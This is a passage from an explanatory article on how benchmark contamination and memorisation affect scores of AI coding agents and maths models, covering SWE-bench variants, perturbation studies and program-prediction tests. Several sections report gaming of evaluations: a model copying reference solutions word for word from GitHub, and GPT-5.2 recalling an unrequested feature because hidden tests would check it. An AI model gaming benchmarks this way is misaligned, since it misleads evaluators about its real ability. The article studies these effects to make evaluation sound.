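| RefactorBench (restructuring Python code) | 39 | 51% | 34% | 33% |
| Issues from C# projects | 75 | 36% | 25% | 12% |

(Liang and colleagues give 53% as the maximum for the seven other projects, but their chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.)

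The last two rows are weak evidence of memory because RefactorBench instructions average 15 tokens, compared with 451 for Verified issues, and the C# tasks are in a different language. The seven other Python projects make a fairer comparison. They include numpy, pandas and PyTorch, which have for years been as public as any project in SWE-bench.

### Project knowledge or a remembered fix

A developer who has worked on Django for years could also name the file. In one Verified issue, ModelBackend.authenticate() makes an unnecessary database query, and anyone who knows where ModelBackend is defined knows which file to open. This expertise will also help with the next Django bug, whereas remembering one particular fix helps only with that bug. Knowing Django well could also raise a benchmark score considerably, since nearly half of the Verified tasks come from Django.

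Newer issues help to separate memory of individual tasks from familiarity with the projects. If models knew the SWE-bench projects unusually well, they should do better on new issues from those projects than on issues from numpy or pandas. On average, they scored 50% on both. Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised individual tasks and are also biased toward the twelve SWE-bench projects. Their results better support the first claim, because the advantage disappears when the issues are new.

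The drop could have other causes. Projects add and move files, so a model may have learned an out-of-date layout, and the newer issues may contain fewer clues. Liang and colleagues compared issue length and repository size for Verified, RefactorBench and the C# tasks, but not for the newer issues.

It is also unclear how much remembering a file path helps an agent. In a normal run the agent can search the repository, so remembering the path may only save it a few commands.

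### Reproducing the corrected code

Remembering the fix itself would be more useful. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked eight of the models to write them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the *5-gram overlap*, the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also occur in the real corrected code. If the real line is `return a + b - c` and the model writes `return a + b - d`, one of its two five-token sequences matches, so the overlap is 50%.

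Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, with 35% on Verified, 29% on other original SWE-bench tasks and 18% on newer issues from the same projects. GPT-4.1 reached only 8% on Verified, although it had named the right file for 63% of those tasks. No model exceeded 18% on tasks from outside the SWE-bench projects.

High overlap can occur without memorization, because people who report bugs sometimes include the solution in the issue text, which the model is given. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that Aleithan and colleagues screened successful SWE-bench patches by hand in 2024 and found that in about a third of cases the solution was already in the issue or its comments.

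Liang and colleagues also compared each model's code with the buggy version of the function. On Verified tasks, the Claude models' code was closer to the corrected version, by about 6 percentage points for Claude 4 Opus. On newer issues, the code from three of the four Claude models was closer to the buggy version. One would expect this if a model had seen the old function in training but not the corrected one.

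Finally, Liang and colleagues showed the models only the lines just before a change and let them continue the file. The models reproduced at least one changed block exactly on 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of Verified tasks. Some of these matches may be good guesses, since *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counts 161 Verified tasks whose fix changes only one or two lines. Liang and colleagues give no figure for newer tasks, which would show how often guessing works.

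### OpenAI's contamination probe

In February 2026 OpenAI published an automated test of whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash remembered tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit information about the task from the target model. It could change its prompts between turns and write the first words of the target's reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

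Gemini's case is the clearest. It was given only the task ID (the word "django" and a number) and produced details of the issue and the complete gold patch, including the line numbers. The patch changes two text patterns so that a username can no longer end in a line break. The ID doesn't mention usernames, so Gemini must have seen the task or its fix.

Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for the astropy issue about automatic data conversion, and quoted word for word the lines that the fix deleted, including a comment. But those lines were in astropy's public code before the fix, and Claude already knew from the question that the issue was about stopping the conversion. The answer shows that Claude knew the source code very well, but it's weaker evidence that Claude had seen this particular fix.

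GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence from the ModelBackend issue and wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds, in the right file and function. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in the wrong place within the function. The real fix first looks for the username under any other name the project uses for it, such as an email address, and stops only if it finds nothing. GPT-5.2's version stops before this search, so it would reject valid logins on sites where users sign in by email. An agent that relied on this memory could submit a patch that looks right but breaks something else.

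In these three cases, a questioner who had the answer kept trying to get the model to recall it. OpenAI's other example comes from an ordinary attempt to solve a task, without such prompting. OpenAI first became suspicious because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One Django task has hidden tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

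Here the model remembered a requirement that the issue had left out. An agent without that memory could have written a reasonable solution and still failed. Searching the repository would not have helped, because the snapshot dates from before the change. In real work, a colleague knows the missing requirement, and a model cannot have learned it from release notes because the feature has not been built yet.

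OpenAI published examples but did not report what share of the tasks each model could recall. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later reported that every model questioned could recall some task-specific detail for over 65% of Verified tasks, and details of the patch or tests for over 18%.

Newer models still show strong recall in some settings. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents build a whole program from a specification based on a public repository. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 tasks on which more than half of the 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original. Eight other models had none. However, *SWE Atlas* (2026), which covers refactoring and writing tests, found that passing patches did not closely resemble the gold patches. It also reports that Anthropic now screens SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation and excludes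 the suspicious ones from its headline scores.

### Scores on newer issues

If remembered fixes raise scores, agents should do worse on issues too recent to be in their training data. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of 1,319 issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025 in 93 Python projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the OpenHands scaffold, solved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings.

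Memory can't be the whole explanation for a gap this large, because the tasks differ in other ways:

- The average fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 103 lines in 3.3 files. Claude solved 48% of tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those that changed three or more files or over 100 lines. Verified has many very short fixes.
- An automated process selected the tasks for SWE-bench-Live, whereas developers screened those in Verified by hand.

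Zhang and colleagues also compared tasks within their own benchmark. Claude solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench, and 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from other projects. The SWE-bench projects are much larger, averaging 223,000 lines of code compared with 68,000, and tasks in larger projects are usually harder. Familiarity might therefore raise the solve rate by more than the 4-point difference. But with only 216 tasks in one group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

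The success rate was also not clearly lower for newer issues. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so its training data could have included fixes from early 2024 but hardly any from early 2025. The model resolved issues from both periods at about the same rate. Remembered fixes therefore probably contributed little to this model's score on SWE-bench-Live, though they may have helped on the SWE-bench Verified tasks, which have been copied much more widely.

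SWE-rebench also collects new issues continuously, so researchers can test a model on tasks that are newer than the model. Chen and colleagues, for example, used its March 2026 tasks, which are all newer than their four models. The models therefore couldn't have remembered the fixes, though they may still have been familiar with the projects. The newer version, SWE-rebench V2, produces tasks without manual work (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026). An agent works out how to install each project and run its tests, and a group of language models filters out unsound tasks.

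SWE-rebench V2 is designed to supply large numbers of tasks for reinforcement learning. A model trained on them will have seen many tasks with the same general form as those in SWE-bench, even when the particular issue is new. A good score on fresh issues is therefore evidence that the agent can repair bugs it hasn't seen, but weaker evidence that it can do other kinds of work.

Another way to keep models from remembering the fix is to write the tasks from scratch. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes one such benchmark, Datacurve's DeepSWE, which has 113 original tasks for 91 active open-source projects. Nobody has added the solutions to those projects, so an agent may know the code well but can't have seen the answer there.

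### Public and private code

SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, lets researchers compare public code with code that has never been on the internet. Deng and colleagues took 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects and bought access to 18 private start-up codebases for a commercial set of 276 tasks. They chose public projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, hoping this would keep AI companies from training on them. The licences seem to have helped only partly. OpenAI's probe found some contaminated tasks in SWE-Bench Pro too, although they were much rarer and no model could recite a complete gold patch.

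The table combines Deng and colleagues' 2025 results with scores from 2026. The newer public scores come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, recorded the newer commercial scores from Scale's site on September 14, 2026.

| Model | Scaffold | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | SWE-Agent | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-Agent | 22.7% | 17.8% |
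| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-Agent | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | mini-SWE-agent | 61.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Muse Spark | mini-SWE-agent | 55.0% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | mini-SWE-agent | 51.9% | 47.1% |

Every model did worse on private code. The 2026 models lost about 10 points on average, and only Claude Opus 4.6's loss was within the margin of error. The size of the loss depends heavily on the run conditions. Claude Sonnet 4's commercial score is 8.5 points below its score in the public run that Scale capped at 50 turns and $2 per task. Morph lists the same commercial score beside a public score of 42.7%, which would mean a loss of 34 points, but that public run allowed 250 turns and unlimited spending.

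The remaining gap fits the idea that models do better on familiar code, but the private code may also just be harder. Deng and colleagues mention that enterprise codebases are hard to navigate. On the public set, success rates ranged from below 10% on some projects to above 50% on others, and models tended to do better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript. A different mix of projects or languages could therefore produce a gap of this size even if the models remembered none of the code. Scale also holds back a third set, with 858 tasks from other public copyleft projects. Scores on that set would show how much of the public score is specific to the published tasks, but Scale has not released any.

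An agent that doesn't remember a fix may look it up, because public fixes, unlike private ones, can be found by searching the web. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, therefore cut off internet access and removed the later project history from a repaired version of the public set. Epoch AI takes the same precautions when it runs SWE-bench Verified. Dan, Da and colleagues also repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* had earlier estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

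On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, and the weakest of the 11 systems 87.2%. The agents could not look anything up, but they could still have remembered solutions from training. As of mid-September 2026, neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-6 Astra had a score on the commercial set, so nobody outside the companies can say whether the strongest models still do worse on private code.

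Some of the extra failures behind a lower score may not be silent. Deng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 submitted a patch in 74% of its failed runs on the public set, while GPT-5 did so in 27% of its failed runs. GPT-5's other failed runs ended with no patch, which a user would notice, mostly because it made mistakes in using its tools. Nearly a third of Claude's failed patches contained syntax errors, which usually show up as soon as someone runs the code, and half of the failed patches were valid code that did the wrong thing.

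### Exposure and dependence

Recall shows that a model has seen the code, the issue or the fix before, but not that the agent would have failed otherwise. A student who saw an exam question in advance might have been able to answer it anyway.

The effect on a benchmark score depends on both. Suppose the model remembers the fix for a share $e$ of the tasks, solves a share $s_1$ of those, and would have solved a share $s_0$ of them without the memory. Memory then adds

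$$e\,(s_1 - s_0)$$

to the score. The tests of Liang and colleagues and OpenAI's probe are evidence about $e$. They say almost nothing about $s_0$.

When an agent looks up solutions, researchers can block the source to measure how many of those tasks it can solve without it. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model solved 351 tasks by copying the reference solution word for word from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, about two-thirds, though it may have remembered some of the solutions.

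If memory worked as copying did in that experiment, $s_1$ would be 100% and $s_0$ about 68%. Models could recall details of the patch or tests for 18% of Verified tasks. With $e$ set to that share, memory would add about 6 points to the score, or 18 points if the agent could have solved none of those tasks by itself. These estimates are rough because the numbers come from different models and benchmarks, and vaguer memories of the other tasks might also help.

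Models do not necessarily rely on memorised answers, even when a benchmark has probably leaked into their training data. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the prompts of 19 coding benchmarks and measured how sharply the output of eight open models got worse, on the assumption that memorised answers are fragile. Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that researchers have long suspected of being in the training data, had sensitivity scores of 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other program-repair benchmarks. The models may have seen the Defects4J fixes and still have learned something more general from them.

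Researchers outside the companies can't remove a fix from a commercial model's memory and run the same task again, but they can rename and rearrange the code until it no longer looks like the version the model remembers.

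## Changing the code while keeping its behaviour

Renaming every file, class and function in Django would not change how it behaves or what fixes its bugs need, but an agent that relies on its memory of Django to navigate the code would lose that advantage. A controlled change like this, made to test whether an agent still performs as well, is called a *perturbation*. Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a system that applies such changes to SWE-bench Verified.

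### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a repository

The system can change a task in four ways:

1. A language model rewrites the issue in different words and a different order. A second model checks that nothing needed for the fix is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
2. A translation program replaces the names of the project's own files, classes and functions. It splits each name into parts and always gives a part the same substitute. If Query becomes Ledger and Set becomes Suite, then QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same.
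3. Functions, classes and methods change places within a file, as far as the code allows. A class that builds on another class still has to come after it.
4. Another agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it does the same thing in a different way.

The system sits between the agent and the repository and shows the agent only the new names. It translates the agent's commands back before running them on the original code, and translates the finished patch back so the usual hidden tests can grade it.

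Reordering and rewriting alter the files themselves, and could break the program or fix the bug by accident. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the hidden tests on every altered repository before an agent saw it. They kept a version only if the regression tests still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also checked 100 random tasks for each kind of change. To save computing time, the system reorders and rewrites code only in files that the gold patch changes, so the rest of the project keeps its usual order.

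### How much the scores fell

Chen and colleagues ran the models in mini-SWE-agent with a limit of 250 actions per task and averaged the results over three disguised versions of each repository.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
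| Code rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |
| Average actions, none → all four | 20 → 33 | 11 → 20 | 46 → 100 |

With all four changes applied, these models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 percentage points. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, falling from 56.7% to 42.3%, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its result isn't directly comparable.

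Renaming accounts for all of DeepSeek's loss and more than half of GPT-5.4-mini's. Rewording the issue made almost no difference, so the agents did not depend on its exact wording. However, a model may well recognise a familiar issue in new words.

The agents also worked much longer. Over 80% of the additional actions by DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini went into exploring the code by listing directories, searching, reading files and running short pieces of code to see the results.

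One Django task was to fix a bug in which the framework overwrites a developer's own method for displaying a field's value with an automatically generated one. With the original names, the agent searched for "get_" followed later by "_display", found the responsible line almost at once, and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, the corresponding methods were called "render_..._label", and the code was in a directory called storage_engine. There the agent explored the whole project, read tests and configuration files, and built a small example to reproduce the bug. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions.

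This agent needed much more effort because of the unfamiliar names, but it still reached the right answer. It finished only 33 actions short of the limit, and a slightly longer search would have ended in a loud failure, with no patch. The pass rates in the table don't distinguish runs with no patch from runs with a wrong patch, so they show that agents failed more often but not how many of the new failures were silent.

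### Lost familiarity or lost information

Chen and colleagues conclude that high scores on SWE-bench Verified depend partly on familiarity with how these repositories look. But names also help readers understand code. A programmer who has never used Django can guess that a QuerySet has something to do with database queries, whereas LedgerSuite suggests accounting. Renaming could therefore slow down even a person or model that had never seen the repository.

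One way to separate the two explanations is to change the names in tasks that the model can't have seen. If new names make every task harder, scores should fall on these tasks too. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini this way on 110 recent SWE-rebench tasks. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the original names and 19 with the new ones. They take this as evidence that new names don't make tasks harder in themselves.

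The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. On the older tasks GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 of its 46.8 points, which is 24% of its successes. The same relative loss on the new tasks would have cost it

$$0.24 \times 19 \approx 4.6$$

tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky runs could hide a difference of that size. The control also covers only one of the four models.

The number of actions is better evidence because it covers all 110 tasks, not just the 19 solved ones. The disguise raised it by 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on the old ones. If the new names only removed useful information, the two increases would probably be closer. Chen and colleagues also noticed that the extra effort on the new tasks was greatest in old, widely used projects, which a model is more likely to know. Both findings point towards familiarity. However, GPT-5.4-mini failed more than four-fifths of the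 new tasks even with the original names, and an agent that doesn't know where to look with either set of names may search for about as long with both.

Renaming interferes with memories of a particular fix as well as with knowledge of the project. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions about three projects outside SWE-bench, where there was no fix to remember. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, again mostly because of the renaming, while DeepSeek's fell only from 73.0 to 72.4. So at least for GPT-5.4-mini, some of the effect seems to come from the names in general rather than from a remembered fix. A convincing control would need several hundred new tasks that the agent can solve about as often as the old ones.

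None of these four models was among the strongest available when the study appeared in September 2026. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with changes that scatter information across a repository. The changes routed each import through a chain of four extra files, renamed the file that needed fixing, put similar-looking fake files near it, and moved constants out of the code into separate data files. The program still behaved the same way.

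The average success rate of eight models on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%, and GPT-5 from 65% to 49%. The agents opened 13 files per task on average, up from about 5. These results are weaker evidence about memory than Chen and colleagues' results, because a human would also find the changed repositories harder to work with. On the original tasks, GPT-5 opened just one file in over half of those it solved, which shows how little searching they require.

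### Predicting what a program does

An agent that can't rely on familiar names has to work out what the code does. Researchers test this ability directly by giving a model a short program and an input and asking for the output. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) gives the usual reasons for choosing this task: success is closely related to understanding the code, and the answer is easy to check.

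Suppose a function returns x + x, but a comment above it describes the result as the square of x. For an input of 3, the function returns 6, but a model that relies on the comment will answer 9. For an input of 2, the code and the comment both give 4, so a test with that input can't show which one the model used.

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made such changes to 1,279 problems and tested 17 models. Some changes affected only the program's structure, by replacing names with generic ones, rewriting conditions in a roundabout form, or adding code that never runs. Others added false statements in comments, in printed messages, or as plausible hints about the result. When the models had to answer immediately, all the structural changes together lowered their scores by 14.0 percentage points on average. False comments lowered them by 13.5 points, false printed messages by 13.3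 and false hints by 11.1.

The effect of renaming supports the idea that names carry information. Renaming lowered scores by 8.2 points on programs people wrote for the LeetCode programming site, but by only 2.4 points on artificial programs whose functions already had uninformative names like f.

False comments raised the average score by about 4% in a reversed version of the task, where a model sees the output and has to find an input that produces it. Several inputs can be correct in this version, and Lam and colleagues found that the comments sometimes led a model to take another shortcut, ignoring part of the program and still finding a valid input.

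#### The effect of reasoning first

The 17 models, most of which date from 2024, were much less easily misled when they worked through the program step by step. False hints then lowered their scores by 6%, compared with 20% when they answered immediately, and false comments lowered them by 15%, compared with 24%. Telling the models to ignore comments had little effect on immediate answers. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step, the instruction raised its score on the LeetCode programs with false comments from 70% to 82%, still below the 92% it scored without false comments.

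Models trained to reason did better still, except for OpenAI's o3-mini. On the LeetCode programs, false hints lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by less than one point. When set to reason at length, o3-mini solved all the original problems, but false hints lowered its score by 28 points. At its low reasoning setting, its score fell by only 20 points, so more reasoning did not reduce the drop.

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, lost only one point, but on 4 of the 479 LeetCode problems it wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In the case Lam and colleagues describe, it first worked out the correct output. Because the hint conflicted with this result, it then recalculated the output again and again, and ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. This failure is obvious, unlike the silent failure of a model that simply adopts the hint.

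But a coding agent can't treat every comment as noise. Lam and colleagues made sure their added comments were wrong, so the code was always the better guide. In a real bug report, the code may be wrong instead. If the function is supposed to square its input, then the comment is right and x + x is the bug.

### Changing the rules of the language

Models may also make mistakes when code looks familiar but its meaning has changed. Real languages differ in this way. Item 1 of a list is the second item in Python, which counts from 0, but the first in MATLAB, which counts from 1. A programmer who switches between them has to suppress the habit learned in one language and follow the rules of the other.

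Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a small C-like language in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave each model a program and a complete set of formal rules for the language, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one version of the rules, pairs of operators swapped meanings, so 7 − 2 equals 9. In another, symbols from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the usual operators and keywords. The ranges in the table cover two ways of writing the rules.

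| Model and programs | Normal rules | Operators swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, short | 75–77% | 2–3% | 48–56% |
| o3-mini, short | 100% | 41–63% | 84–95% |
| GPT-5-mini, short | 99–100% | 79% | 94–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short | 99–100% | 97–98% | 94–100% |
| GPT-5-mini, long | 51–55% | 14–17% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long | 69% | 26–39% | 47–49% |

On the short human-written programs, typically 19 lines long, most models had more trouble with a familiar symbol in a new role than with a completely strange one. This is consistent with habit getting in the way, because a strange symbol has no habitual meaning. The models could read the rules, and most matched formal rules to plain English descriptions almost perfectly in a separate multiple-choice test, but they failed when they had to keep applying them.

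Swapping operators hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs, so this is not a fixed limit of language models. The long programs are randomly generated, typically have about 800 lines, and take about 190 steps to execute, compared with 20 for the short ones. Gemini got almost a third of them wrong even under normal rules. If swapping the operators had added the same small risk of error at every step, Gemini would still have scored above 50% on the long programs. It scored well below that, so length and unfamiliar rules together seem to cause more errors than their separate effects would explain.

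In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) set an easier task in the same language, where the model only has to decide whether a program is valid and, if not, which rule it breaks. They took 491 valid programs and made five faulty versions of each, for example by adding a division by zero. When the operators are swapped, `*` means division, so `8 * 0` is an error and `8 / 0` is valid.

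The tests covered only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. One of the best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, was right about 98% of the time on short programs under normal rules, but only 71% to 77% with swapped operators. Its usual mistake was to accept a faulty program, which is a silent failure. On programs translated from C++, this accounted for 695 of its 822 wrong answers, partly because the test contains five faulty programs for every valid one. The model accepted about 14% of the faulty programs.

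### What running the code adds

The model cannot run the program in any of these tests. A coding agent usually can, and an interpreter ignores comments and applies only its own language's rules. For the function that returns x + x, a single run with the input 3 gives 6.

Chen and colleagues' results fit the idea that running unfamiliar code helps an agent cope with it. Short runs of code to see how something behaved accounted for 31% of the extra actions that DeepSeek-v4-Flash took in disguised repositories, compared with 4% for GPT-5.4-mini, which mostly searched and read. DeepSeek lost 8% of its successes and GPT-5.4-mini lost 24%. But the two models differ in many other ways, and DeepSeek took far more actions of every kind, so the comparison doesn't prove that running code caused DeepSeek's smaller loss.

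Even after an agent runs the function and sees that it returns 6, it still has to decide whether 6 is what the users wanted. In the earlier astropy example, the agents knew what the old code did but misjudged what it should do.

### Reaching the right function and still failing

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether unfamiliarity mainly makes it harder for agents to find the right code. If so, better search tools would solve much of the problem. The study used records of 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds. It compared the files each agent opened and the functions it read and edited with those that the gold patch changes. For each failed run, it recorded the earliest stage at which the agent had covered less than half of the right files or functions. The table shows the results for GPT-5 in the SWE-Agent scaffold. PolyBench Verified, the second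 benchmark, has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

| Where the failed run went wrong | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Did not open the right files | 7% | 19% |
| Opened them but did not read the right functions | 4% | 41% |
| Read the right functions but edited others | 21% | 9% |
| Edited the right functions, but the patch was wrong | 68% | 31% |

For five of the seven models on SWE-bench Verified, between 60% and 69% of failed runs with the SWE-Agent and OpenHands scaffolds had edited the right functions. Reviewers are most likely to miss these failures because the patch changes the part of the program where they would expect the fix.

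GPT-5 failed to find or read the right code much more often on PolyBench than on SWE-bench. This fits the evidence that models have learned where things are in the SWE-bench projects, but PolyBench also has different languages and kinds of tasks, and any of these could explain the difference.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much it helps to know the right file. Each time GPT-5 opened a file that the gold patch changes, it received a message saying that the file was relevant. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 66.0% to 70.6%. The agent still had to find the file, so the experiment doesn't measure the full benefit of remembering a path. But it suggests that most of the remaining difficulty lies in writing the fix.

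#### Losing a correct fix

Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 failed SWE-Agent runs that had edited the right functions. In 40% of them, the agent had abandoned or overwritten its own progress. In most of these, the agent had edited the right file at least three times, but the final patch contained none of those edits. In 97 runs, the agent had written something close to the gold patch and later damaged it. In five of those, it had at one point written exactly the gold patch. All five of these earlier versions passed the hidden tests when Kim and colleagues submitted them.

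In another 33% of the 914 runs, the agent changed the right place but got the logic wrong, for instance by putting a condition at the wrong point or calling the wrong function. The boundary between the categories is rough because an automatic rule sorted the runs by how much text the agent's edits shared with the gold patch. A second person who classified 100 of the runs agreed with the rule on the broad category 90% of the time.

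Abandoning good work accounted for 22% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 64% in the longest quarter. Unfamiliar code makes runs longer, so it could lead to more failures of this kind. However, a hard task can also cause both the long run and the failure. Damage to an almost correct fix was equally common in short and long runs.

Kim and colleagues propose saving an edit as soon as it passes the existing tests, which would protect a correct fix from later changes. But an agent would also save a wrong patch that passes those tests.

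#### Too much to read

*On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) compares repairs by models that received different amounts of the code around a bug. The additional code helped when the fix depended on it, but in other cases it distracted the model from the bug or encouraged unnecessary changes. For a SymPy issue about comparing zero with a Boolean value, more context led to a speculative redesign when a small correction was needed.

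Li and colleagues saw a related problem in their altered repositories. Agents opened more files but were then more likely to keep exploring and less likely to start editing. In one task, agents had to restore a missing link in a chain of imports. GPT-5 succeeded in 11% of cases by itself and in 82% when given a short description of how the repository had changed. The description removed much of the difficulty, but the result shows that GPT-5 could usually make the repair once it understood the structure.

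### Debugging long code without tools

A model can use tools to read a repository a little at a time, as an agent, or it can receive a large amount of code in one prompt and write the patch in one attempt. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. As an agent, GPT-5-nano solved 31% of the tasks, and its runs usually stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. With a single prompt containing 64,000 tokens of code, including every file that needed changing, it solved none, and Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7%.

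The prompt contained the files, so the models can't have failed because they couldn't find them. Many of the patches still had wrong line numbers or referred to files that did not exist. These failures are mostly loud, because a patch like that can't be applied to the code. These errors also make it hard to tell whether the models misunderstood the bug or just failed to write a long patch in the required format without a tool to check it.

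*Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with an older but larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model solved 38% of SWE-bench Verified with the code in its prompt and no tools or scaffold, while carefully tuned agent scaffolds reached 32% in the same comparison. A model without tools can therefore sometimes handle long code, and GPT-5-nano's score of zero probably results as much from its small size and a strict output format as from the length of the code.

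## Changing competition problems

Renaming the classes in Django doesn't change the fix for a bug, so an agent that remembers the fix can still use it. But a small change to a mathematics problem can change the answer, which makes a remembered answer wrong.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) alters problems like the following. Ten people sit at a round table, and someone picks three of them at random. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to pick three people, and in 10 of them the three sit together, so the answer is 1/12. The table shows four ways to change the problem.

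| What changes | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ten guests at a circular table | 1/12 |
| Numbers | Twelve people instead of ten | 3/55 |
| Method | The three speak in a set order, and each must sit next to the previous speaker | 1/36 |
| Whether there is a solution | Pick eleven of the ten people | None |

A model that has memorised the answer 1/12 can solve only the reworded version. One that has learned to count groups of neighbours can also solve the version with new numbers, but it will get the other two versions wrong unless it detects that its usual method no longer applies.

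### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) carried out the best-known early test of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, keeping the numbers about as large as in the originals, and tested 25 models. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the scores on the altered ones, which suggests that some originals were in the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, though GPT-4o's score barely fell.

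Scores also varied between the 50 sets of altered questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because luck could produce them. A model with an 80% chance of getting each question right would score about 18 points higher on its best set than on its worst by luck alone.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then added clauses that don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered the score of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by over 65%, and o1-preview also did much worse. Subtracting the five is a typical shortcut, since almost every number in a school problem is needed for the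 answer. Some models may also have guessed that they were supposed to leave out the small kiwis.

Newer models handle new names and numbers much better. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 1,000 pairs of original and altered GSM-Symbolic questions. Its score fell only from 97.9% to 96.6%. It answered 18 questions correctly in the original version but not the altered one, and 5 the other way round. The altered questions were public before the model's training data ended in February 2025, so it may have been trained on some of them too. Kutakh did not test the effect of adding irrelevant clauses.

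Writing code did not help. Haiku lost 1.7 points when it wrote a single program for each question, and 1.4 when it wrote and ran code step by step. The differences between the methods could be due to chance. On one question about corn and cannoli, both coding methods failed on 9 of the 11 altered versions, while ordinary written reasoning failed on 2. Running code prevents arithmetic slips, but if the model has misread the question, the program will run without an error and return a wrong answer.

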